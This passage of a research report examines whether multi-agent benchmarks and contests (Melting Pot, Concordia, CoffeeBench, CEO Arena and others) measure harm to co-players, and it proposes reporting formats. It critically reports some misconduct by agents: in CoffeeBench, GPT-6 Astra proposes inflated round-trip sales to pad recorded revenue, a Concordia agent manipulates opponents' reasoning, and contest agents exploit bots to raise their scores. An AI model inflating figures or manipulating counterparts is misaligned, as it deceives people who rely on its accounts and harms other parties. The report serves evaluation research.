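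An average can also obscure harm to individual players. Astra's rivals gained $350.33k in total, but Qwen lost $50.24k, $90.48k and $41.60k beside Astra at the three seeds. A positive total is therefore no evidence that every rival benefited. Qwen's losses do not prove that Astra reliably harms it, because Qwen gained $47.59k in one of the two repeated runs. To identify which bots were harmed in Melting Pot, an evaluator would need to measure the externality on each bot separately and keep the bots in the same slots in both runs.

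Gains and losses can even cancel out for a single bot, if it does better in some episodes and worse in others. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But only the second harms anyone, because half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

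Their formula separates the two kinds of outcome before averaging. For a bot, with $R_j$ its return beside the focal players and $R'_j$ its return in the matching episode with the reference policy, it becomes

$$\text{harm}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; R'_j - R_j)\right] \qquad \text{benefit}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; R_j - R'_j)\right]$$

The externality is the benefit minus the harm. If the focal players add 10 to a bot's return in half of the episodes and take away 10 in the other half, the externality is zero, but the harm and the benefit each average 5. The two episodes being compared must have the same chance events. If apples grow in different places in the second run, some of the measured harm is due to chance, and even a policy compared with itself would appear to do both harm and good. Using the same seed helps at first, but the runs diverge once the players act differently.

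Finally, background return ignores the goals the designers trained the bots to pursue. An altruistic Clean Up bot that gets zapped can't clean for 50 steps, but it loses few apples, if any. In Gift Refinements, a visitor that accepts gifts and gives nothing back lowers the generous bots' in-game return, even though they are doing exactly what their training rewarded.

An evaluator could score each bot by its training reward instead of the game's own reward. Whether that would be better depends on what the bots are for. If a bot stands in for a person who wants apples, the game's reward is the right measure, even if the bot was trained to clean. This choice doesn't arise in CEO Arena, because the instructions tell every model to maximise the same score that Yan and colleagues use to measure harm. But the customers in CEO Arena have no score, so if companies did better by charging more, the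 benchmark would record a gain for the market and miss the loss to customers.

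## Do later benchmarks and competitions report effects on co-players?

Some multi-agent evaluations report only the tested agents' score, as Melting Pot's main results do. Others add up the rewards of everyone in the game. A few, including CEO Arena, report separate figures for the tested agents and the players around them.

### The Melting Pot contest of 2023

Teams competed on Melting Pot's focal score in a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that over 600 people took part and 23 teams reached the final evaluation. Each team submitted agents for four games: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 51 held-back scenarios and ranked the teams by normalised focal return.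 Eight teams beat the best baseline.

The contest was meant to reward cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's web page *Cooperative AI Contest* lists agreement on metrics for cooperation among the event's aims. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", and social welfare as the total return of all players, bots included. But they left that total out of the score and instead chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. A team could still rank higher by harming the bots wherever harm scored higher than cooperation.

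The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules that the winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote for each game instead of training agents. In Territory: Rooms, each focal agent starts by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and treats any neighbour that doesn't follow the sequence as a bot. The agents then claim free walls and the bots' walls. From step 70 they break through walls to reach more territory, and they try to move within zapping range of any bot they can reach. When two players first see each other, they fire the claiming beam as a greeting. A player that fires it more than eight times must be a bot, because a focal agent has only eight others to greet.

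The 2021 agents apparently never learned to exploit the bots while sparing one another. The Marlshmallows team could write a policy that did this in Territory: Rooms because they knew whose rewards would count toward the score.

Other teams had similar ideas. Team rookie's agents recognised one another in Territory: Rooms by painting only the middle of the four surrounding walls at the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another and either cooperate weakly with the bots or defect on them. MeltingTeam also considered it ideal to defect only on the bots, but found it hard to distinguish them from its own agents using images alone, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. This difficulty led the team to treat the bots better, although the scoring rule gave it no reason to spare them.

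The winner's rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma did not distinguish focal agents from bots. Its agents preferred red resources, which are for defecting, and then approached the nearest available player. This hurt other focal agents as well as bots, and the score reflected the harm that focal agents did to one another. Trivedi and colleagues found the winner especially weak in this game.

Recognising teammates need not lead to harm. In Clean Up, the winner's agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the rest went to eat. A cleaner left the river after 20 steps of seeing enough other players there or no dirt. Where the bots clean in response to others' cleaning, the agents prompt them to start and then leave the work to them. The organisers describe a similar case as not necessarily antisocial, since the bots also need a clean river.

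After the contest, the organisers examined the returns of the background bots that played alongside the 12 best teams' agents. Teams with high focal returns often had low background returns, and the problem was worst among teams that hand-coded rules. In one example, two focal agents kill the only bot and then share the territory.

The organisers published charts of the bots' returns for each team and game but did not use these returns in the ranking. Every team faced the same scenarios, so the difference between the bots' returns when playing with two different teams is an externality, with one team as the reference policy. A lower return does not by itself prove that a team harmed the bots, because the other team may have helped them more, for example by cleaning the river. It also matters which bots were affected. In the public scenarios for Territory: Rooms, every bot was either an aggressor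 or idle. Zapping an aggressor may be self-defence, and an idle bot would have earned nothing anyway.

The contest's organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not anticipated hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than one, and suggest studying the background players' return as a secondary metric. Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the contest and recommended more complete and less repetitive labels for what each scenario demands. Such labels would help explain a high score but would not show how the agents affected the background players.

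### The Concordia contest and other tests of language-model agents

The successor contest, at NeurIPS 2024, replaced the pixel worlds with text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes, chose pubs with friends, negotiated alliances between villages and played social dilemmas on a reality show. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small language model with 9 billion parameters. A separate program called the game master decided what happened and scored the players.

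Smith and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. The main text bases the score on the proportion of players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies. According to the appendix, however, individual returns determined the scores, which the organisers converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A selfish agent would find it much harder to do well under the first rule than under the second. As a safeguard, the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent needed to cooperate skilfully to earn a high return.

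That safeguard does not determine how the players divide the gains. Suppose a seller pays 2 coins for fruit that is worth 6 to a buyer. Any price between 2 and 6 benefits both. At 4, each gains 2, while at 5.5, the seller gains 3.5 and the buyer 0.5. The higher price harms nobody compared with no deal, but it leaves the buyer 1.5 coins worse off than an equal split would. Individual return rewards the higher price as long as the buyer accepts it.

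Some entrants looked for advantages of this kind. One built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by echoing and altering what they had said. Two other agents, Secret AIgent and Sherlock, tried to detect copies of themselves or potential colluders, but finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the initial Elo ranking. This is weak evidence that such strategies fail, because the small model often did not carry out the strategies the entrants intended. The agent that won the final round looked for common ground while also considering its own profit.

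The organisers also asked a language model to rate the agents' transcripts for traits such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness. These ratings describe how an agent behaved, but not how much its co-players gained or lost. The game master calculated scores for the co-players too, but Smith and colleagues do not report them separately.

Researchers have also run language-model agents on Melting Pot. Cross and colleagues, for example, judged a GPT-4 agent by its own reward. A focus on focal returns can also affect which games researchers choose. An appendix in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes choosing four Melting Pot games by how much earlier models' results varied. The published results for version 2.0 cover only focal returns, so a game in which agents earned similar amounts but treated the bots very differently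 would appear to have little variation.

### What a collective total can hide

Adding up everyone's rewards brings the bots into the score, but it does not protect them from a transfer. Suppose two focal players and three bots share an orchard that yields 75 apples whatever they do:

| | Share equally | Take apples from the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Each focal player | 15 | 27 |
| Each bot | 15 | 7 |
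| **Collective return** | **75** | **75** |

With *m* focal players and *n* bots, the change in the total is

$$\Delta T = m\,\Delta R_{\text{focal}} + n\,\Delta R_{\text{background}}$$

which is zero whenever the focal players gain exactly what the bots lose. Here, the focal players gain 24 and the bots lose 24.

Much the same happens in the Territory games, where painting over ten of a neighbour's walls lowered the total by only 2.5 in the earlier example. Ranking the 2023 contest by collective return would therefore have done little to discourage teams from taking over the bots' territory. In Chicken, the total even rises when a hawk exploits a dove. Collective return is better at detecting waste. It would have shown the damage in the earlier orchard example, where zapping cut the harvest from 85 apples to 46.

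Trivedi and colleagues mention two other measures of social welfare. Nash welfare is the product of the players' returns, and Rawlsian welfare is the return of the worst-off player. In the table above, the product falls from 759,375 to 250,047 and the minimum falls from 15 to 7, so both measures detect the transfer. But both would also have fallen if the bots had taken apples from the focal players instead, so neither shows who benefited. The product is also hard to interpret in games with negative returns, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

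Some researchers use the total reward because they want to study teamwork. *CoDreamer* (2024), a paper on communication between agents, uses Daycare, Coop Mining and two cooking games from Melting Pot, and gives every player the same reward, the sum of all players' individual rewards. It leaves out the test scenarios and their bots. In Daycare, a point earned by the parent counts the same as one earned by the child, so they no longer have a conflict of interest.

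*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has nine social dilemma games, mainly adapted from Melting Pot 2.0 and rewritten to run much faster. A billion training steps in Coins take less than 3 hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours for the original, depending on the training software. The agents play with others trained in the same way, so the score doesn't leave out a separate background population. *SocialJax* measures more than collective return, but its main results report collective return, which doesn't show how rewards are divided among the players.

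Guo and colleagues add a measure of behaviour for each game, such as the number of polluted tiles cleaned in Clean Up or the amount of gold mined in Coop Mining. These measures can mislead when used alone. In Commons Harvest: Open, the measure is how many apples remain on the map. Agents trained to be fully altruistic left about 38 apples and earned 255, while agents that shared a common reward left about 24 and earned 420. The altruistic agents left apples for others, and too many went uneaten.

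In Coins, the measure is how many coins of its own colour each player collects. If one player takes all of its own coins and half of its partner's, its count is the same as if it had taken only its own, but its partner's count falls. The measure would therefore make the victim look less cooperative than the player who harmed it.

The suite's best evidence about co-players comes from its Schelling diagrams, which plot the average returns of cooperators and defectors separately as the number of cooperators changes. Guo and colleagues took the cooperators from agents trained on a common reward and the defectors from agents trained on their own reward, and ran 30 episodes. Let $R_c(l)$ be a cooperator's average return when *l* of the *N* players cooperate. The effect of replacing one cooperator with a defector, on each of the cooperators who remain, is then

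$$e = R_c(N-1) - R_c(N)$$

This is an externality with a cooperator as the reference policy. In Commons Harvest: Open, a single defector severely reduces the others' returns, usually by eating the last apple in a patch. In Commons Harvest: Closed, where the apples are in two separate rooms, more than one defector is needed to do comparable damage. Guo and colleagues use the diagrams to check that the games are social dilemmas. To evaluate a new agent this way, they would need to put that agent in the defector's place.

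### Language-model companies in shared markets

In the newer market benchmarks, the co-players are companies, and the money they make can serve as their return. Vending-Bench Arena, released by Andon Labs in 2025, has several vending-machine businesses compete for the same customers, and Yan and colleagues describe it as scoring the competing agents. These scores show how well each company did, but not how much it lost because of another, which would require a reference policy.

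*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The tested model runs one roaster for 90 simulated days, while another model, usually Claude Sonnet 5.5, runs the other five firms. The headline score is the tested roaster's net income. The main results also include its revenue, gross margin and computing costs, but no figures for the other firms.

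Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with an average net income of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. Astra had higher revenue than Sonnet ($45,778 compared with $35,560) but a lower gross margin (40% compared with 52%), so their gross profits were almost the same, at around $18,300 for Astra and $18,500 for Sonnet. Astra spent about $27,500 on the goods it sold, while Sonnet spent about $17,100.

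The farmers may have earned more beside Astra, since a roaster's costs include what it pays for beans. Sugiura and colleagues found that Sonnet bought its inputs far more cheaply than the other models. When a roaster bargains down the price of a given batch, the farmer loses what the roaster saves. But Sonnet could also have saved money by buying more from the farm with lower production costs, which often delivers late or short. We can't tell from the roaster's income alone how Sonnet saved money.

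CoffeeBench already has most of what an evaluator would need to measure a model's effect on the other five firms. Sugiura and colleagues tested two simple policies as the roaster, one that does nothing and one that follows sensible trading rules, and either could serve as the reference policy. They also released records of the agents' actions. An evaluator could compare the other firms' incomes when each model runs the roaster with their incomes when the rule-based policy runs it. The comparison would need many runs, because the rule-based roaster's own income averaged $3,163 with a standard deviation of $3,475 over three runs.

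In a separate experiment, both roasters had to meet a revenue target. Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could record more revenue. Sonnet refused every proposal, but other models often accepted. An evaluator who measured the effect on the rival by its recorded revenue would count the trades as a benefit, even though they mislead anyone who relies on the accounts.

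*Market-Bench* (2026) combines results for each agent with measures of the whole market, including the Gini coefficient and other indices of inequality, the market share of the four largest sellers, and the proportion of agents still active. In a typical run, inequality rises quickly, the four largest sellers gain market share and fewer agents remain active. These trends could indicate that a few companies are driving out the rest, but a market-wide index doesn't identify which companies gain or lose. The Gini coefficient is the same whether the tested company ends with 30 and its rival with 10, or the reverse. The benchmark also logs each agent's funds, stock, bids and sales at every step, so an evaluator could calculate separate figures for the co-players.

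### Harm scores in text games

Text games offer an older precedent for reporting harm alongside a game score. In 2021, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which the player's possible actions are labeled by whether they are good or bad, whether they affect the player or others, and how serious they are. The researchers reported an immorality score alongside the share of each game that an agent completed. MACHIAVELLI, released by Pan, Chan and colleagues in 2023, extended the approach to 134 choose-your-own-adventure games and added measures of behaviors such as power-seeking and deception.

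The other characters in these games follow a script and earn no rewards, so the harm scores depend on labels. Labels can capture an attack on a character who has no reward to lose. Background return would miss such an attack on an idle Territory bot. But labels depend on the annotators' judgement, and they cannot measure how much a learning co-player would have earned if the agent had behaved differently.

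| Evaluation | Year | Headline score | Figures for co-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket | 2021 | Share of the game completed | Immorality score based on labels |
| MACHIAVELLI | 2023 | Game reward | Harm scores based on labels |
| Melting Pot contest | 2023 | Normalised focal return | Background returns for the top 12 teams, in charts |
| Concordia contest | 2024 | Elo rating | No separate figures found |
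| *CoDreamer* | 2024 | Based on the sum of all players' rewards | Included in the total |
| SocialJax | 2025 | Collective return | Separate returns for cooperators and defectors, to check the games |
| Vending-Bench Arena | 2025 | Each competitor's own score | Competitors' own scores |
| *Market-Bench* | 2026 | Results for each agent | Market-wide inequality, concentration and participation |
| CoffeeBench | 2026 | Tested roaster's net income | None found in the main results |
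| CEO Arena | 2026 | Company's own score | Effect on each rival, compared with a reference policy |

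## Should evaluation suites report effects on co-players?

CEO Arena reports how each model affects its rivals, but it ranks the models only by the average score of the companies they run. Yan and colleagues place GPT-6 Astra first with $116.94k and GPT-5.6 Sol second with $98.44k. A suite can keep one headline score and still publish a second figure for effects on co-players. The reasons Melting Pot's designers give for using focal return mostly concern the choice of headline score.

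### The designers' case for focal return

To rank algorithms, a suite has to give each one a single score. If it reported return and harm separately, the results would not determine whether an agent that earns more ranks above one that does less harm. Leibo and colleagues wanted a main score that was easy to interpret and would expose unsolved problems. Focal return fits these aims because it measures how well the tested agents did among unfamiliar co-players in every scenario.

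Agapiou and colleagues in effect also require the main score to work across the whole suite. Collective return doesn't work in zero-sum games, where it is zero whether the agent wins or loses. Background return would also be a poor main score, because the top agent would be the one that gave the background players the most, even if it did so by letting every defector exploit it.

These are good reasons to rank agents by focal return, but they don't count against publishing other results, such as the background return that the designers themselves propose. Evaluators can leave a secondary figure blank where it has no meaning. Similarly, in 2021 the designers had no prosocial agents for the zero-sum games, but still reported those agents' results in the other games. They also published Elo ratings next to the average scores, and calculated the ratings separately for the competitive games and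 the rest.

To meet its designers' aims, Melting Pot needs to report more than a ranking. Agapiou and colleagues worry that capabilities researchers may build and deploy systems first, and only then consult the people who study social consequences. They want Melting Pot to let capabilities researchers simulate those consequences early, which they call its human compatibility purpose. The 2021 paper gives the example of self-driving cars, which must deal with strangers "who may well be human", and both papers suggest that harm to bots may indicate harm to people. For Commons Harvest: Closed, the designers acknowledge that the score ignores how rewards are distributed, even among the focal players. If a suite with these aims publishes only focal returns, its users cannot see much of what it simulates.

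Some other benchmarks already go beyond a single score. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for agents that both compete and cooperate, warns that two algorithms can earn the same return under one reward function and behave quite differently under another. A published ranking may therefore reflect the benchmark's choice of reward function more than the algorithms. To address this, the platform offers three reward functions and a separate audit of behaviour. The reward functions use an agent's own payoff, a weighted mix that includes its partners' payoffs, or the average payoff. Earlier, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) graded agents on both the reward they earned and how well they avoided unnecessary side effects.

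Leaderboard users also seem to want more detail, though not necessarily about harm. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) asked computer science researchers how they use language model leaderboards. Seven of the eight participants wanted to see costs, and the paper recommends breaking results down by task.

### Objections to a second figure

Even if bots have no welfare, their losses are worth counting because a person, or somebody else's agent, may later be in the same position. A policy that takes a cooperating bot's coins might do the same to a cooperating person. Leibo and colleagues claim only that effects on bots may be an indicator, and developers would have to check this by putting people in the bots' slots.

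The check could have either result, because people may not tolerate treatment that a bot accepts. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that act on statistical beliefs about the other players) in a trading game. People seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. The Bayesian agents maximised their surplus, but the other side frequently rejected their offers. An unconditional cooperator in Melting Pot never refuses in this way, so an exploitative policy might harm people less than it harms the bot, and also earn less from them. For agents that work alongside people, the paper recommends measuring strategic behaviour and alignment as well as outcomes.

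Competitive games raise a different problem, because harming the other side is the point. Evaluators should not penalize an agent for winning at rock-paper-scissors, where background return adds no information. But not all competitive games are zero-sum. In CEO Arena, Sol and Astra both came out ahead, but only Sol's rivals lost on average. Reporting this difference does not imply that Sol cheated, but someone choosing a model to deploy in a real market would want to know about it.

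The objection that harming one player may protect the rest is harder to answer. In the version 2.0 scenarios of Commons Harvest: Open, five focal players share the apples with two bots that strip patches bare. In one scenario the bots are quick to zap others, and in the other they never zap. Agapiou and colleagues recommend zapping the bots in both scenarios whenever they come too close to a patch.

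Research on punishment gives some support to this advice. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to adjust how often they punish and to punish more severe defections more heavily. This method reduced costly and ineffective punishment and promoted cooperation better than existing methods. However, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that selfish agents may punish cooperators to stop them from succeeding.

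Returns can help distinguish these uses of zapping, but a count of zaps would not. If zapping saves a patch, even the zapped bots may end up with more apples. If it only removes competitors, the focal players gain no more than the bots lose. Sometimes the zapped bots will lose while everyone else gains. No measurement can settle whether that is acceptable, but unless the suite reports the bots' returns, people outside the project won't know about the tradeoff.

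Finally, developers may start to optimise any figure that a suite publishes. An agent can easily do well on background return by staying out of everyone's way, as random play did in the cooking scenarios, or by giving the bots whatever they want. The prosocial agents of 2021 had some of the second weakness. In Stag Hunt, the prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE did about as well in training as the selfish versions, but their test scores were closer to random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

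Publishing focal return alongside background return exposes passive and over-generous agents, because they earn little for themselves. Evaluators can also stop giving credit for generosity, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do in the version of their training reward that penalises only losses. They warn that the agent might still do harm and then "just enough good" to make up for it. In an orchard, for example, it could zap a bot early on and later leave it enough apples that the bot's total for the episode shows no loss.

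### Could one weighted score replace both figures?

A suite could try to avoid the second column by adding the co-player's reward to the headline score. For two players, with a weight *w* on the other player's reward, this gives

$$\text{weighted score} = R_{\text{own}} + w\,R_{\text{other}}$$

The weighted score equals the focal return when *w* = 0 and the collective return when *w* = 1. A weight in between might discourage exploitation without rewarding an agent for letting others exploit it.

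The 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple test, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. If the bot cooperates, the focal player scores 3 + 3*w* by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the bot defects, the focal player scores 4*w* by cooperating and 1 + *w* by defecting.

| | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 1/3 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bot cooperates** | | | |
| Focal player cooperates | 3.6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Focal player defects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
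| **Bot defects** | | | |
| Focal player cooperates | 0.8 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Focal player defects | 1.2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

At *w* = 0.2, the score still favours exploiting the cooperator. At *w* = 0.5, it favours cooperating with the cooperator, but also giving in to the defector. Both changes happen at the same weight. Exploiting a cooperator stops paying when *w* is larger than the focal player's gain divided by the cooperator's loss:

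$$w > \frac{4-3}{3-0} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Giving in to a defector starts to pay when *w* is larger than the focal player's cost divided by the defector's gain:

$$w > \frac{1-0}{4-1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

So no fixed weight can discourage the first without encouraging the second. The thresholds coincide because cooperating lowers the focal player's reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) calls this property "equal gains from switching". A game has it when the rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to the same total as the two players' rewards when only one defects, as they do here (3 + 1 = 4 + 0).

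Game theorists have derived the same threshold in other ways. Willis and colleagues let the two players agree to share their rewards, and show that cooperation becomes the best choice once each keeps less than three quarters. At three quarters, the ratio of the weight on the other player's reward to the weight on one's own is 1/3. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction of everyone's total reward to each player's payoff. Their formula gives a fraction of 1/2 for this game, so a player's own reward counts 1.5 times and the other's 0.5 times, which is also a ratio of 1/3.

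In those papers, it is not a problem if cooperating is the better choice even against a defector, because sharing rewards gives both players a reason to stop defecting. But Melting Pot's bots have already finished training, so a bot that always defects will keep defecting no matter how evaluators score the focal player. A weight that would work well as an agreement between players can therefore reward an agent for letting a bot exploit it.

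Version 2.0 makes matters worse by raising the reward for defecting on a cooperator from 4 to 5. Cooperating with a cooperator now scores higher than defecting only when *w* exceeds 2/3, but cooperating with a defector scores higher whenever *w* exceeds 1/4. At *w* = 0.5, the best policy is therefore to defect on bots that cooperate and cooperate with bots that defect. Against a cooperator, an agent scores 5 for defecting and 4.5 for cooperating. Against a defector, it scores 1.5 for defecting and 2.5 for cooperating.

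The weight needed varies between games. In Melting Pot's version of Chicken, a hawk gains 2 from a dove that loses 1, so exploitation is no longer worthwhile only if the dove's reward counts more than twice as much as the hawk's own. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of their rewards agents need to share in three Melting Pot substrates. They trained agents on their own rewards, then gradually increased sharing until the group's reward was about as high as at any level of sharing. They repeated this with five random seeds.

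In Commons Harvest, the seven agents needed to count each other player's reward about 0.4 times as much as their own. The group earned an average of 540 at that weight, compared with 295 at a weight of one third. In Clean Up, the required weight was about 0.5. In Externality Mushrooms, sharing did not help, and the group's total fell slightly. Eating a mushroom there makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent can profit in the long run from eating the green ones, which benefit everybody, even if it values only its own reward. These weights are for training a group whose members all share, so a suite could not simply adopt them for scoring. They suggest, however, that no single weight would suit every substrate.

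If the score combines average returns, the weight needed on the background players' return also depends on the number of players in each group. Suppose each pair of players in the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma meets once. The weight must exceed 7/3 to discourage a lone visitor from defecting on seven cooperators, but only 1/9 to discourage six residents from defecting on two. If the score instead uses the background players' total loss divided by the number of focal players, the threshold is 1/3 in both cases.

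A weight that depends on the bot can solve the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a weight of 0.5 for cooperators and 0 for defectors, the focal player does best by cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow for this by giving each player its own "caring coefficient". But the evaluators would have to decide whose losses count, and a reciprocator may cooperate in one half of an episode and defect in the other.

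Another option is to score each encounter by the lower of the two rewards. In the 2021 game, cooperating with a cooperator would score 3 and exploiting it 0, while cooperating with a defector would score 0 and defecting against it 1. The score would therefore favor cooperation with cooperators and defection against defectors, as it should. The rule works less well in larger games. Among altruists in Clean Up, the player with the lowest return will often be a bot that spends its time at the river, so the score would hardly change however well the focal players did.

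*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses a logarithmic fairness measure, which gives more weight to losses that leave a player with very little. The weight that makes cooperation worthwhile still depends on the game's payoffs. An exploited cooperator in Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma earns zero, and returns in Coins can be negative, so the logarithm is undefined in both cases.

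### What a report could contain

If no single formula works, a suite can report effects on the bots separately. The best format depends on what readers need to distinguish. In the following three examples, a focal population exploits a cooperator, zaps bots that deplete an orchard, or eats apples while altruists clean the river. The first example uses ten encounters under the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and ignores removals, while the other two use invented figures. The reference policies are, in order, to cooperate, never to zap, and to spend some time cleaning.

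| | Exploiting a cooperator | Zapping depleting harvesters | Eating among altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 1 focal, 1 bot | 5 focal, 2 bots | 3 focal, 4 bots |
| Focal return: reference policy | 30 | 20 | 200 |
| Focal return: tested policy | 40 | 60 | 300 |
| Background return: reference policy | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Background return: tested policy | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| **Bots' total loss per unit gained** | **3** | **0.15** | **0.03** |
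| **Share of its return each bot loses** | **100%** | **75%** | **20%** |

The simplest report lists the focal and background returns in adjacent columns, so readers can apply their own weights without having to agree on them. But the columns can mislead if they leave out the reference policy's results. Eating among altruists looks like the most one-sided case, with 300 for each focal player and 8 for each bot, but the bots would have earned only 10 under the reference policy. With the reference results included, the exploited cooperator stands out, because it lost its entire return while the focal player's return rose by a third.

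**Loss per unit gained.** This figure divides the bots' total loss by the focal players' total gain:

$$\text{loss per unit gained} = \frac{-\,n\,\Delta R_{\text{background}}}{m\,\Delta R_{\text{focal}}}$$

Apt and Schäfer use a similar ratio, the "appeal factor", which divides a player's gain by the resulting loss in everyone's total reward. For exploiting a cooperator it is 1/2, because the player gains 1 and the total falls by 2. The ratio of co-players' loss to the focal player's gain separates exploiting a cooperator from the other two cases. The cooperator loses 3 for every 1 the focal player gains, while the harvesters lose 0.15 and the altruists 0.03. A policy no longer raises the weighted score once *w* exceeds 1 divided by this ratio.

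The ratio can be misleading when the focal player's gain is small. In CEO Arena, Sol's rivals lost about $1.70 for every dollar Sol gained, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's rivals lost about $7.20 for every dollar Flash gained. Flash's ratio was higher because it gained only $13.62k, even though its rivals lost less than half as much in total as Sol's did. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the reference policy and its rivals also lost money, so there was no gain to divide by. The same would happen with a focal player that flails in Boat Race or eats orange mushrooms. A suite that publishes the ratio should therefore also publish the two amounts used to calculate it.

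Evaluators could continue to rank agents by focal return but exclude any agent that harms the bots beyond a set limit. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), a paper on judging recommender systems by their effects on everyone involved, lists turning some measures into constraints as one way to combine them. With a limit, a high score can't compensate for severe harm, but agents within the limit get no extra credit for generosity.

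Setting the limit is difficult. If bots may lose at most 10% of their reference return, all three policies fail, including the one under which each altruist loses just two apples. If each bot may lose at most 5 points, eating among altruists passes and the other two fail. Zapping the harvesters fails under both rules, even though the seven players together earn 310 instead of 140. It would pass if the bots later returned to a healthier orchard and earned 30 each.

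With a limit, small differences can also decide whether an agent passes or fails. Compared with the reference policy, Sol left its rivals worse off at two of the three economic seeds in CEO Arena and better off at the third. Under a rule against any loss, Sol's result would have depended on the seed, so evaluators would need enough runs to be confident about whether an agent meets the limit.

Breaking the results down by type of bot would show losses to cooperators, bots that deplete shared resources, and altruists in separate rows. Readers who object to exploiting cooperators but accept some force against bots that deplete resources could then judge each separately. An over-generous agent would also be easier to spot, because defectors would account for part of its high background return.

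The breakdown has to be by bot because some scenarios mix types. In one version 2.0 scenario of Coins, the partner is sometimes a pure cooperator and sometimes a pure defector. In one Boat Race scenario, a single focal player meets four bots that flail and one that paddles. If the focal player lowers the paddler's return by 50 points and does not affect the others, the average background return falls by only 10. The designers' scenario descriptions already contain most of the labels such a report would need. Reciprocators could have their own row, so that nobody has to reclassify them whenever they switch between cooperating and defecting.

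For purely competitive games, a suite could leave out background return, as the designers did in 2021, and note that any gain is the other side's loss. Games should be classified this way based on their rules. In the Territory games, painting over a neighbour's walls moves reward from one player to another almost one for one, but the games are not purely competitive because the players could have divided the land peacefully. All the cases in the table would stay in the main results, because none of them is zero-sum.

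Team games such as Capture the Flag don't need a separate column for effects on co-players, even when some of the bots are teammates, because teammates share the focal player's payoff. The focal return therefore already shows whether the focal player helped them. A separate column would be useful only if a suite added team games in which players on the same side could earn different amounts.
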